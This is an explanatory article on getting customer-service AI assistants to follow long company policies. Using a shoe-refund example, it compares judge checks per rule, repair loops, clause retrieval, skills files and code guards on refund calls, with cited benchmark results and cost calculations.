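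The shop could still copy the method by noting beside each rule, in a comment the assistant doesn't see, which complaint or error led to it. When someone later wants to delete the gift card clause, they can check whether the original problem still exists.

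## Does checking each rule separately beat one long prompt?

A company can delete rules so the model has fewer to break, or it can keep its policy and check each answer for broken rules before the customer sees it. The *single-prompt design* puts the whole policy in one prompt and relies on the model to apply it. A *per-rule check* adds a separate test of whether the answer, or an action the model plans to take, breaks one specific rule.

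### Draft, check, repair and check again

For the shoes, the shop's assistant first drafts a reply and proposes a refund, without sending either. The system then calls a judge model six times, once for each applicable rule. In each call, the judge receives the draft, one rule and the facts that rule depends on, and checks whether the draft follows the rule. If the customer paid with a gift card but the draft refunds a Mastercard, the payment check fails, and the system returns the draft to the assistant with the broken rule and a request to correct it. All six checks then run again, because a correction can break a rule that the first draft followed. The system issues the refund once a draft passes every check. If a draft still fails after two or three rounds, an employee takes over.

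The judge needs the order record as well as the reply, because a promise to refund "the original payment method" sounds right even when the proposed refund would go to the wrong card. If a rule depends only on a date or an amount, a few lines of code can replace the judge.

The system could also give the judge all six rules in one call and ask for six verdicts. This is *joint checking*, while *separate checking* uses one call per rule. Joint checking takes fewer calls, but the judge has to apply many rules at once, as the assistant did. In the experiment by Harada and colleagues, the judge became more lenient as the list of rules grew.

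### Six checks or 200?

Suppose the assistant keeps each rule 99% of the time, a check catches 80% of violations, and repair always succeeds. Per-rule accuracy then rises to 99.8%, and the share of replies that follow all six applicable rules rises from 94.1% (0.99⁶) to 98.8% (0.998⁶). With 1,000 requests a day, faulty replies fall from 59 to 12.

Checks also raise false alarms. If each one wrongly flags 1% of the drafts that keep its rule, and these errors are independent, the chance that n checks flag a faultless draft at least once is:

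1 − 0.99ⁿ

The table compares six checks with a check for every rule in the policy, for the first round of checking on 1,000 requests.

| | 6 applicable rules | All 200 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 48 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| False alarms | 59 | 1,999 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 45% | 2% |
| Faultless drafts flagged | 5.9% | 86.6% |
| Calls per request, including the draft | 7 | 201 |

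The 194 extra checks catch nothing, because a reply about shoes can't break a rule on customs duties. They also make it hard to get a draft approved, because each repaired draft has the same 86.6% chance of a false alarm. If the errors vary at random between rounds, a faultless draft needs about 7.5 rounds on average to pass all 200 checks, or roughly 1,500 calls for one refund. If the judge makes the same mistake every time, the draft never passes. With only six checks, about one draft in ten needs a second round, and the average request takes about eight calls.

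A false alarm can also damage a good reply, because it triggers a repair that nobody needed. The overall effect of a check on its own rule is:

new accuracy = p + (1 − p) × c × r − p × f × d

Here p is the accuracy before the check, c is the share of violations the check catches, r is the share of caught violations that the repair fixes, f is the false-alarm rate, and d is the chance that an unnecessary repair breaks the rule. With the figures above and d at 10%, the check raises accuracy by 0.8 percentage points through repairs and lowers it by 0.1 through false alarms. If the assistant follows the rule 99.9% of the time before the check, the gain shrinks to 0.08 points while the loss stays at 0.1, so the check slightly lowers accuracy overall.

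The shop should therefore run checks only for rules that apply to the request, and prioritize those the assistant breaks fairly often. A rare but expensive mistake may still justify a check, especially if an employee reviews the flagged reply instead of a model correcting it automatically.

### How much repair helps

In practice, repair often fails. Elder and colleagues tested three repair methods on writing tasks with two to ten rules. In Detect+Repair, a judge model lists the broken rules and the model rewrites its response to fix them. In Map Reduce, the model writes a new version for each broken rule, then merges them. In Best-of-N, the model rewrites the response five times, the judge estimates how many rules each version keeps, and the system picks the highest-scoring one.

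Best-of-N helped most. With ten rules, it raised the share of rules that Llama 3.3 70B followed from 66% to 70%. If failures are independent, the chance of following all ten would rise only from 1.6% to 2.8%. The judge, which was also Llama 3.3 70B, was right about 73% of the time. When the researchers replaced it with verifiers that made no such errors, per-rule accuracy reached 75%. The judge's mistakes therefore eliminated about half of the possible gain. Even with perfect checking, the model still broke a quarter of the rules, because none of the five rewrites followed them all.

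Best-of-N removed about an eighth of the violations with the judge and a quarter with the verifiers. If the shop's checks did no better, 94.8% or 95.6% of replies would follow all six refund rules, instead of the 98.8% calculated above. The shop's checks would probably do better, because correcting a card number is easier than meeting a word count alongside nine other rules, and the models in this test date from 2024 or earlier.

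A judge this inaccurate would be a bigger problem for the shop than it was in the experiment. Llama broke a third of the rules in the experiment, so many of the judge's flags were correct. If 73% accuracy meant that the judge wrongly flagged 27% of the rules that replies followed, six checks per reply would flag 85% of the refund replies that followed every rule.

The study also found that rewriting a draft worked better than writing five responses from scratch, though rewriting used slightly more computation. Map Reduce improved results slightly more than Detect+Repair but used much more computation. Explaining each violation to the model slightly reduced the improvement. Repair seldom caused the model to stop addressing the question; with ten rules, this happened in 7 of 538 responses.

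*Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (Park, 2025) found that rewriting a whole response often broke rules the earlier version had followed. Park's system, Re5, therefore checks each type of rule in its own prompt, gives the model a short summary of what failed, and has it edit only the affected parts. A judge model preferred the revised responses to the originals 64% of the time. According to Park, some earlier methods scored below 50% on this kind of comparison, which means they improved rule-following but made the responses worse overall.

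### Self-correction and retries

A simpler alternative to separate checks is to ask the model to check and revise its own response. When Vasileva tried this with three models, all-rules accuracy didn't change for Claude Opus 4.7, but it rose by 3.7 points for GPT-5.5 and by 11.5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Asking for a plan before the first draft made no consistent difference.

Vasileva suggests that self-correction fixes borderline responses and so helps most where a model is least reliable. DeepSeek's large gain fits this, but GPT-5.5 gained more than Claude Opus 4.7 despite being more reliable. Some second attempts produced no response, so the comparison is approximate.

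Five attempts at each prompt brought a larger gain, but only a little over two-fifths of what independent attempts would have produced. If every prompt were equally hard, a model that succeeds a third of the time would succeed at least once in five independent tries 87% of the time. If the model instead always fails on 45% of prompts and succeeds 60% of the time on the others, its average is still 33%, but it succeeds at least once in five tries on only 54% of prompts. This 21-point gain is close to the 22 to 24 points that Vasileva measured. The models were repeating the same mistakes, even though the five responses were almost always different texts.

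This doesn't contradict Vasileva's finding that different rules fail almost independently within a response, because this result comes from comparing repeated attempts at the same prompt.

These gains are an upper limit for most companies. Vasileva's verifiers could pick out a good response among the five, but a company without verifiers would need a judge model to do so. Retries also help little when the assistant misreads a rule, since it will probably misread it again, whereas a failed check at least identifies the rule to look at.

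### One rule at a time or all at once?

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) contains the most direct comparison of separate and joint checking. Three judge models assessed chemistry answers, chatbot replies, essays and dialogues that people had already rated. The judges made 5,003 assessments in each mode, first with one criterion per call and then with all the criteria for an item in a single call. Nine sets of material and three judges give 27 comparisons.

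In 16 of the 27 comparisons, the difference in accuracy between joint and separate checking was reliably under five points. Each method was clearly better in two comparisons, and the other seven were inconclusive.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, joint minus separate | +1.5 points | +1.4 points | +0.3 points |
| The same, without the essays | −0.5 points | −0.7 points | +1.2 points |
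| Verdicts that differed between modes | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Verdicts that differed when a joint call was repeated | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| Cost of separate checking | $1.84 | $20.59 | $4.18 |
| Cost of joint checking | $1.01 | $11.52 | $3.40 |

Joint checking clearly won two comparisons, both on the essays, which the judges rated on several scales, such as vocabulary and syntax. The judges rated essays poorly in either mode. Luna matched the human rating 14% of the time with separate calls and 20% with joint ones. Company rules are more like the yes-or-no criteria for the chemistry answers and health advice, where accuracy was practically equal in all six comparisons.

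The items averaged about five criteria and rarely had more than ten, so the results support putting the shop's six applicable rules in one call, but not all 200.

Separate checking used 4.9 times as many calls but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, because most of the cost comes from the judge's reasoning and verdict on each criterion, which both modes require. At Luna's average cost per verdict, checking 1,000 replies a day would cost about $2 a day for six separate rules and about $74 for all 200. At Gemini's average, it would cost $25 and $823. Refund cases with long order records would cost more. For the cheaper judges, then, false alarms are a stronger reason than price not to run all 200 checks.

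The judges agreed with the human labels on only 70% to 80% of the yes-or-no criteria. Some of those criteria are debatable, while a rule about which card to refund is much clearer. Still, the 1% false-alarm rate in the refund example is an optimistic assumption, and the shop would have to measure its own rate on replies that employees have reviewed.

Adding a second judge may help less than expected, because Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges tend to make the same mistakes. If two judges each had a 1% false-alarm rate, both would wrongly flag the same rule once in 10,000 checks if their errors were independent, but more often if their errors overlapped. The researchers also tested Jev, a cheap model that returns only a probability for each possible verdict. On graded criteria where Jev was most confident but wrong, the three other judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared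 with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

### When the other rules change a verdict

Checking criteria separately and checking them jointly can give similar average accuracy but different individual verdicts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested four open models on health conversations with up to ten criteria each. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in separate and joint checks for 88.7% of criteria, but its verdicts matched on every criterion in only 36% of conversations. If each criterion matched independently at the 88.7% rate, all the verdicts in a nine-criterion conversation would match 34% of the time (0.887⁹), which is close to the observed 36%.

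Random variation explains little of the disagreement, because the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated an evaluation. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, by contrast, repeating a joint call changed more than half as many verdicts as switching modes did.

The effect also grew with the number of criteria. When Qwen3-32B scored answers to science questions from 0 to 4, its joint scores differed from its separate ones by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight. Reordering the criteria or adding irrelevant ones also changed verdicts. If the shop checked all 200 rules together, the 194 that don't apply could therefore affect the verdicts on the six that do.

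A changed verdict isn't necessarily a worse one. The paper compares both kinds of check with GPT-4.1's verdicts on the health conversations.

| Judge | Separate checks agree with GPT-4.1 | Joint checks agree with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% |

Joint checks agreed with GPT-4.1 more often than separate checks did for the two smallest models, and slightly less often for the other two. GPT-4.1 also makes mistakes, so agreement with it only roughly measures accuracy. The researchers nevertheless treated the separate verdicts as the standard and trained the models to reproduce them in joint checks. This training made all four models' scores on the science questions much more consistent, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's agreement with GPT-4.1 in joint checks of the health conversations from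 77.3% to 73.1%. The researchers acknowledge that related criteria can give a judge useful context.

Checking several policies in one prompt can look very inaccurate when the score requires every verdict to be right. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) evaluates two models that classify text under whatever policy a company supplies. OpenAI gave them several content policies in one prompt and counted a case as correct only if the model's labels were right under all of them. The larger model scored 46.3%, the smaller 43.6%, GPT-5 with reasoning 43.2%, and OpenAI's best internal model 52.2%.

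These scores don't show that the policies interfered with one another. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies or the accuracy with one policy at a time. If errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean 86% accuracy on each of five policies, or 93% on each of ten.

### Batches and relevance filters

A system can also divide a long list into batches. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) presents a tool that checks the documentation of an AI system against laws such as the EU's AI Act. A model compares each section of the documentation with each article of the law. With Claude Sonnet 4, about 10 to 15 comparisons per call worked best. Beyond 15, the answers became shorter and less accurate and often left out important details. In batches of that size, the shop's 200 rules would take 14 to 20 calls.

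PASTA also avoids useless checks. When someone adds a law to the tool, a model rates how relevant each type of section is to each article, from 0 to 5. PASTA skips pairs that score 0 or 1 and leaves pairs with very inconsistent ratings for a person to review. This cut the cost of an evaluation by 44.9%. Checking a system against five laws takes less than two minutes and costs about $3.

The tool's ratings correlated with those of human experts at 0.76 for relevance and 0.63 for how serious a violation was. This suggests that models select which checks to run more reliably than they carry them out.

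The shop could do something similar by listing in advance the rules that apply to each type of request. If the list left out 5% of the applicable rules, the share of violations caught would fall from 80% to 76%, and all six rules would hold in 98.6% of replies instead of 98.8%. That small drop is worth accepting to avoid nearly 2,000 false alarms a day, unless the list omits a rule for which a single violation is very expensive.

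OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content its internal safety model should check. It runs some of those checks in the background so that users don't have to wait, and it can still intervene if it finds a problem. The shop could check a reply's tone in the background too, but it would have to finish checking the payment before sending the money.

### A bank's loan checker

Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, tested checking each rule separately on a real policy, the Austrian bank Erste Bank's principles for lending to companies. The document is 50 pages long and has 90 numbered paragraphs. A model first went through the paragraphs one by one and kept those that require something of a loan application. Over five runs it found 37 such rules, 33 of them in every run. Voboril used the 36 that appeared in at least three runs.

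Claude Opus 4.8 then checked 11 real applications against each of the 36 rules, one rule per call, for 396 checks. It could mark the application as compliant, non-compliant, a *policy exception* (a permitted departure that staff must record) or lacking information, or ask for a manual review. If a rule applied only under a condition that the application didn't meet, the application counted as compliant with that rule.

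The bank already knew of 13 exceptions in these applications, and the checker marked 11 of them (85%). With only 13 cases, the true rate could be from about 55% to 98%. In one of the two misses, the model identified the exception but marked the rule as compliant because the application had already disclosed it. In the other, it failed to determine whether some loan conditions listed at the end of the application belonged to the new loan or an earlier one.

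The checker also found problems that the bank's reviewers had missed, such as missing collateral. But 106 of the 396 checks did not return "compliant", nearly ten per application. Some of these were false alarms, and Voboril found that the system tended to flag too much. An expert reviewed only a selection of the findings, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Several findings also described the same issue, because related rules cover different aspects of the same subject.

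Ten findings may be acceptable for a large business loan that an employee reads closely anyway, but the shop couldn't have someone read ten for every pair of shoes. Voboril also didn't check all 36 rules together, so the test shows that separate checks can find real violations, but not that they find more than a joint check would.

### Rules that a judge can't assess alone

A separate check can give the wrong answer when the judge is given only part of the relevant policy. Suppose a customer returns a kettle that broke after six months. A judge given the 30-day limit without the exception for faulty goods will flag a correct refund as a violation, and the assistant may then change its reply and wrongly refuse the refund. The same judge could get this right if it were given both clauses.

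Erste Bank's checker reduces this problem by storing each rule with its conditions and exceptions. While extracting a rule, the model can look up country-specific threshold tables and other paragraphs that the rule refers to. The checker still can't see everything a rule depends on. Most of the 25 checks that ended with "missing information" concerned documents it couldn't open. Voboril proposes letting the system reason across rules, partly to reduce false alarms.

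Repairs can also depend on one another. Suppose one check flags a missing shipping deduction and another flags an incorrect refund total. Separate repairs might each subtract the shipping fee, charging the customer twice. A single repair call that lists both problems is less likely to make this mistake, which is a reason to prefer Detect+Repair to Map Reduce for rules that affect the same amount.

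The shop should therefore group its checks by the decision they concern, even if that means putting several clauses in one call. The return window and its exceptions belong in one check, and the rules on the refund amount belong in another. The language of the reply can have its own check, since no other clause affects which language to use.

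## Does retrieving only the relevant clauses beat giving the whole policy?

*Clause retrieval* shortens the prompt, whereas per-rule checks leave it as it is and look for mistakes afterwards. A program searches the policy and gives the model only the clauses that seem to apply, so the shop's assistant might read ten rules instead of 200. A shorter list should make each rule easier to follow, but the assistant can't reliably follow a rule that the search missed.

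### From the policy to a short list

The shop first splits its policy into clauses. In *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026), which tests chatbots on requests that trigger several company rules at once, a model records the condition under which each clause applies, the part of the response it governs, and its effect. The model also keeps the original wording so a person can check the result. For the gift card clause, the condition is that the customer paid with a gift card, the governed part is the refund method, and the effect is that the money must go back to that card.

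The shop then builds an index. A keyword index records which words each clause contains. An *embedding* index turns each clause into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Liu and colleagues also have a model label every sentence of a policy with the tasks it covers, which helps with rules that apply to many kinds of request.

When a request arrives, the system forms a query and retrieves the clauses that best match it. The customer's message is often a poor query. Someone who wants a refund on shoes may not mention the gift card, which appears only in the order record, so the query should include facts from the order. Some systems then use a second model to reorder the best 40 or so matches and keep the top ten, a step called *reranking*. The assistant writes its reply from the selected clauses.

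### Four ways to select clauses

The simplest system runs one embedding search per request. A second design uses a classifier to assign the request to a topic, such as refunds, then loads every clause filed under that topic. Ordinary code can also do the sorting. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose prompt is divided into sections, and a program checks each section's condition before loading that section.

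In a third design, the agent runs its own policy searches, so it can look up the order, notice the gift card and search again. *Dynamic System Instructions and Tool Exposure for Efficient Agentic LLMs* (Franko, 2026) proposes a more automatic version that selects new instructions and tools before every step and has a fallback for when the search results have low confidence.

The fourth design uses skills files. As *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) explains, the model first sees only the name and a short description of each skill, and the system loads the full guide when the task calls for it. This is known as *progressive disclosure*. The model does the sorting here, so a skill with a vague description may never load. (Workflow graphs, which supply the rules for one step at a time, fix the selection in advance.)

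### How often must the search succeed?

Let r be the search's *recall*, the share of applicable clauses that it finds. Suppose the model breaks every rule whose clause is missing. It then keeps a rule only if the search finds the clause and the model follows it, so retrieval wins when:

r × accuracy with the short prompt > accuracy with the full policy

Say the assistant follows each rule 99% of the time with the full policy and 99.5% of the time with a short prompt. With 95% recall, its accuracy on each rule is 0.95 × 0.995, or 94.5%. It then follows all six rules on the shoes 71.3% of the time, compared with 94.1% with the full policy. Retrieval matches the full policy only if recall reaches 0.99/0.995, or about 99.5%. This threshold is the same for any number of applicable rules, but falling below it lowers accuracy more when more rules apply.

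The less accurate a model is with the full policy, the less recall retrieval needs to do better. The table holds short-prompt accuracy at 99.5%, and its last column assumes the model happens to follow half of the rules left out of its prompt.

| Accuracy on each rule with the full policy | Recall needed if every missed rule is broken | Recall needed if half of missed rules still hold |
|---|---|---|
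| 99% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| 97% | 97.5% | 94.9% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 80.8% |
| 80% | 80.4% | 60.6% |

The last column is more realistic for some rules. An assistant will usually reply in the customer's language without being told to, so missing that clause does little harm. If g is the chance that the model keeps a rule it hasn't seen, the left side of the condition becomes:

r × accuracy with the short prompt + (1 − r) × g

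For the gift card clause, g may be close to zero. Missing an exception can also make the model misapply another rule. If the search found the 30-day limit but not the exception for faulty goods, the model would wrongly apply the limit to faulty goods.

The 71.3% also assumes that the search misses each clause independently, but a topic classifier usually finds all six clauses or none. If it picks the right topic 95% of the time, all-rules accuracy is 0.95 × 0.995⁶, or 92.2%, which is only slightly worse than the full policy. To match the full policy, it must pick the right topic 97% of the time. A search that misses clauses independently would have to find each one 99.5% of the time to find all six that often.

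The short prompt's advantage isn't guaranteed either, because a search also returns clauses that don't apply. If these extra clauses lower accuracy from 99.5% to 99%, retrieval can't beat giving the whole policy, even if it finds every relevant clause.

The identity check, the refund time and the language of the reply concern nearly every refund, so the shop can always keep those rules in the prompt. If it does, only the other three rules depend on the search, and 99% recall is enough to match the full policy.

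### Why policies are hard to search

A search engine looks for text that resembles the query, but the clauses that apply to a case are often worded differently from the query. In *Inject or Navigate?*, Hany, ElSheraey and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in legal agreements, where a limit on liability may depend on a term defined 20 pages earlier, a clause's threshold may be in a schedule at the back, and a later amendment may replace the clause. In the shop's policy, a rule that managers must approve refunds above a certain amount might be in a chapter on staff permissions.

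General prohibitions are especially easy for retrieval to miss. One of Liu and colleagues' example rules requires an agent to list the details of any database update and get the customer's consent before making it. The rule applies to a refund, but it shares no words with "I'd like my money back for these shoes".

Shared words can also mislead. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems*, built a test around nine prohibitions that includes harmless requests using the same words. For example, one rule bans access to a session's temporary files, and a permitted request asks to store some working files temporarily. In clause retrieval, it is safer to retrieve a few clauses too many, because a false match like this only makes the prompt longer, while a missed prohibition can lead to a violation.

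Sometimes a rule about one part of a request affects how the agent should handle another part. In one task from *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), a bank customer wants to close a savings account and then open a business account. The bank won't open a business account for anyone who has a closed account on record, so the agent has to open the business account first. An agent that searches only for the rules on closing accounts will close the savings account first, which makes the customer ineligible for the business account.

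One remedy is to store the links between clauses, so that retrieving a clause also retrieves those it refers to. Hany and colleagues extract these links with ordinary code. This works only when the text states the link, and an exception written years after the general rule may not mention that rule. The shop could add missing links by hand or store each exception in the same clause as its rule.

### A bank with 698 documents

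τ-Knowledge is probably the closest published test of a whole policy against retrieval. Its fictional bank has 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens in total, covering products, internal procedures and the software functions an agent may use. The 97 tasks need an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 function calls each. An attempt succeeds only if the bank's database ends up in exactly the right state.

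Shi and colleagues tested three models in four setups: with the entire collection in the system prompt, with an embedding search that returns ten documents at a time, with ordinary file-search commands, and with only the documents each task requires. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | No documents | All 698 documents | Embedding search | File search | Only the required documents |
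|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning effort) | 1.0% | 11.9% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.3% | 8.8% | 18.6% | 20.6% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.8% | 11.1% | 12.9% | 15.7% | 33.2% |

Search roughly doubled the success rates of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on seven more of 388 attempts with embedding search, a gain that could be due to chance.

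GPT-5.2 succeeded on 32.7% of tasks when the prompt contained only the required documents, but on 11.9% when it contained all 698. Both prompts included everything the task required, so the large drop came from adding about 680 unneeded documents. If a task succeeds only when 9.5 independent steps are all correct, accuracy on each step fell from about 89% to 80%.

With those two figures, the simple break-even condition would require about 90% recall. GPT-5.2's embedding search found only 43% of the required documents on average, yet search still won easily, so a missed document evidently doesn't always cause a failure here. The 43% average also includes failed attempts, and recall was probably higher in the successful ones.

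Search also made the results more repeatable. When GPT-5.2 succeeded at a task once, it succeeded again on the same task 68% of the time with embedding search and 19% of the time with all the documents in the prompt, as calculated from how often it succeeded twice in two attempts. A company testing the full-prompt version could therefore wrongly conclude from one success that the agent can handle a task.

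GPT-5.2 cost $1.00 per task with embedding search and $0.24 when it received only the required documents. Embedding search cost more because the agent searched about 18 times and reread the results. Shi and colleagues don't give the cost of putting the whole collection in the prompt.

Newer models do better at searching. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, an update on the same benchmark, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 37.4% of attempts when it could choose among keyword search, embeddings and file commands. It made 9.1 searches per task, down from 19.4 for GPT-5.2. The strongest agents searched again whenever the conversation changed, for example when a customer mentioned a medical emergency, while weaker ones searched once at the start. The update has no results for newer models with the whole collection in the prompt. Those scores may have risen as well, because models can now use far more rules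 from a single prompt than they could in 2025.

### Legal agreements and the price of a cached prompt

Retrieval did no better than the full text in a test on legal agreements, but it was cheaper. Hany and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 questions about six documents totaling about 163,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 then compared pairs of answers with a reference answer and could declare a tie. The table covers the 18 questions answerable from the documents, while the costs also include two that weren't.

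| Method | Tied with the full text | Full text better | Cost for 20 questions | Cost with the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search with reranking | 16 | 2 | $0.64 | $1.61 |
| Model picks sections from an index | 18 | 0 | $1.21 | $1.61 |

In the second method, the model reads an index with headings, short summaries and labels such as "contains a deadline", and chooses up to ten sections. Code then fetches those sections and any others they refer to. Both questions on which embedding search did worse depended on several linked clauses, so missed clauses are a likely cause, but the researchers didn't measure recall.

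These ties are weak evidence of equal accuracy. Two answers also tie if they are equally wrong, and even 18 ties out of 18 are consistent with a true tie rate as low as 81%. When the researchers banned ties in an earlier test with other questions, the judge preferred the full text 10 times out of 15, which could be chance. The researchers also work for Syntheia, the company that developed the index.

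Their cost analysis applies more widely. AI providers offer *prompt caching*, which stores the processed form of a repeated text and charges less for reading it again. At the prices in the study, a million input tokens cost $3.00 normally and $0.30 from the cache. The full text is therefore cheaper per question if:

tokens in the full text < 10 × tokens retrieved

The shop's 200 rules take up about 8,000 tokens, or 40 each. Reading them all from the cache costs $0.0024 per model call, the same as sending 20 retrieved clauses at the normal price. Retrieving ten clauses instead would save about $1.20 per 1,000 calls, less than the cost of a single wrong refund. The cache in the study expires after five minutes without use. A shop with 1,000 requests a day gets one every 86 seconds on average, so its cache would usually stay active. A company with only a few requests an hour would lose most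 of the discount.

### Skills loaded on demand

In *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at Workday, a business software company, compared loading every skill at the start with loading one on demand. They hid a random code in each skill's full text, named a purpose such as travel, and asked the model for the matching skill's code. The table shows how often two small models answered correctly.

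| Skills | Qwen3-8B, all loaded | Qwen3-8B, on demand | Qwen3-14B, all loaded | Qwen3-14B, on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 68% | 38% | 42% | 96% |
| 50 | 29% | 64% | 13% | 72% |
| 100 | too long | 79% | too long | 100% |

Loading on demand was usually far more accurate, and with 50 skills it used 71% to 82% fewer tokens. But it took Qwen3-8B slightly longer, 2.01 seconds instead of 1.75, because the model had to make an extra call. The failures at 100 skills come from the models' limit of about 32,000 tokens, so they don't measure accuracy.

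The on-demand scores don't fall steadily as skills are added. Qwen3-14B did better with 100 skills than with 50, so the similarity of the skills may matter more than their number. Each task needed only one skill, and the model only had to find that skill, not follow it. If a refund needs both a refund skill and an identity skill, the model could miss either one.

Larger models may not need skills files until there is a lot of text to search. In *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents answered questions about novels either by searching the raw text or by using a skill with an index of chapters. With a single novel, GPT-5.4 mini in the coding tool Codex scored 74% on open English questions from the raw text and 75% with the skill. Even without the skill, it searched for the names in each question and read only the passages around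 them. With 20 novels, it scored 26% from the raw text and 46% with the skill.

Splitting the skill further, with a separate skill for every chapter, brought the score with 20 novels back down to 27%. In another agent program, this design lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score on multiple-choice questions about single novels from 91% to 64%. He and colleagues think this happens because the descriptions of all the chapters stay in the prompt and crowd it. For the shop, this favours a few broad skills, such as refunds and deliveries, over one for each of its 200 rules. But a question about a novel usually names someone to search for, whereas a refund request doesn't name the approval rule.

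Skills files can also stay in the prompt throughout and make up for a poor search. Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, added three such files to the prompts of five models on the τ-Knowledge tasks. The files take up about 4,600 tokens and cover the bank's main procedures, how to talk to customers and how to search the documents. On average, they made no difference to the success rate.

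The average combines two opposite tendencies. Among tasks where only one version of the agent succeeded, it was the version with skills files in 42.4% of cases when the model had all the required documents, and in 62.7% when it had to search for them. The files seem to help when they supply rules that the search missed, and to be unnecessary or slightly distracting when the prompt already contains those rules. This supports keeping the most common rules in the prompt and searching for the rest.

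### Policies of a few hundred rules

These results don't answer the question for the shop, whose policy is about a twenty-fourth the size of the bank's collection. Direct comparisons on policies of a few hundred rules are hard to find, and related work often uses retrieval for another purpose. The retrieval tests in *PolicyGuard* (2026) search the contract under review and leave the policy guideline whole. Yang and colleagues' relevance filter leaves the full policy in the cached prompt. Chakrabarti's test of shortened instruction files is somewhat closer, but those cuts were permanent, whereas retrieval selects clauses separately for each request.

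For a policy of 8,000 tokens, giving the model the full text is the better starting point. A capable model probably follows most of the rules already, so a search would have to find nearly every relevant clause to do better, and caching makes the extra text cheap. The same may be true of a handbook of 15,000 tokens, the median in HANDBOOK.md, although agents follow those handbooks much less reliably. At 195,000 tokens, the evidence favours searching for the relevant clauses. Policies of around 50,000 tokens fall in between, and a company with one should test both designs on its own cases.

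Such a test takes a few days of staff time. The shop could take 200 past requests and have employees mark the clauses that apply to each. At six clauses per request, the search would have 1,200 clauses to find and could miss only six at the break-even recall of 99.5%. The employees should read the missed clauses as well as count them, because losing the rule on manager approval does far more harm than losing the one on the language of the reply. The shop should then run the assistant on the same requests with both prompts, since recall alone doesn't measure how much the shorter prompt helps.

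## Can rules be moved out of the prompt into code or training?

A language model still has to apply the rules whether they are all in one long prompt, checked one at a time, or retrieved by clause. A *guard* is code outside the model that allows or blocks an action according to a rule, regardless of how the model interprets the policy. A company can also try to train the rules into the model.

### From a sentence to a guard

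The shop's policy says that a refund must go to the payment method the customer used. To send a refund, the assistant calls a software function with an order number, an amount and a destination. The sentence therefore becomes a condition on that call:

allow the refund only if destination = payment method recorded for the order

The guard runs whenever the assistant calls the function, before any money moves. In the gift card case, it looks up the order and compares the gift card on record with the Mastercard in the call. Because they differ, it blocks the refund and returns an error that quotes the rule, so the assistant can correct the destination and try again.

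The identity check, the return window and the shipping fee can become conditions on the same refund call. The other two rules that apply to the shoes concern what the assistant writes, so a guard on the refund function can't check them. Suppose the assistant keeps each of the six rules 99% of the time, the guards catch every violation of the four coded rules, and the assistant always recovers from a block. All-rules accuracy then rises from 94.1% to 0.99², or 98.0%.

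Language models can write the guards. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a model lists the rules that apply to each function, with examples of requests that follow or break them. For cancelling a flight, one rule allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and another requires the customer's explicit confirmation. A model then turns the examples into software tests and writes guard code, revising the code until it passes the tests or the model reaches its limit on attempts. According to the paper, a finished guard can use the details of the function call, the conversation and read-only database lookups.

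### Results on an airline's policy

Most of the evidence comes from the airline tasks in τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench. The airline's software carries out any well-formed request, including ones the policy forbids, so an agent that breaks a rule gets no warning. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures left the database in the wrong state without any error message. They wrote four guards by hand. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a small model, Gemma 4 26B, to extract rules from the policy, and checked those rules with ordinary code. *PolicyGuide* includes a rerun of the guards that Zwerdling and colleagues released.

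| Source | Agent | Tasks | Success with policy in prompt | Success with guards added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwerdling and colleagues | not named | 22 forbidden requests | 45.0% | 68.5% |
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | all 50 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | all 50 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | all 50 | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| *PolicyGuide* (rerun) | GPT-5.4 | all 50 | 64.0% | 57.5% |

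The GPT-4o mini result is the most reliable, because a repeat with three times as many attempts gave almost the same gain. The gains for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are less certain, although *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports a similar rise of 15 points with another set of guards.

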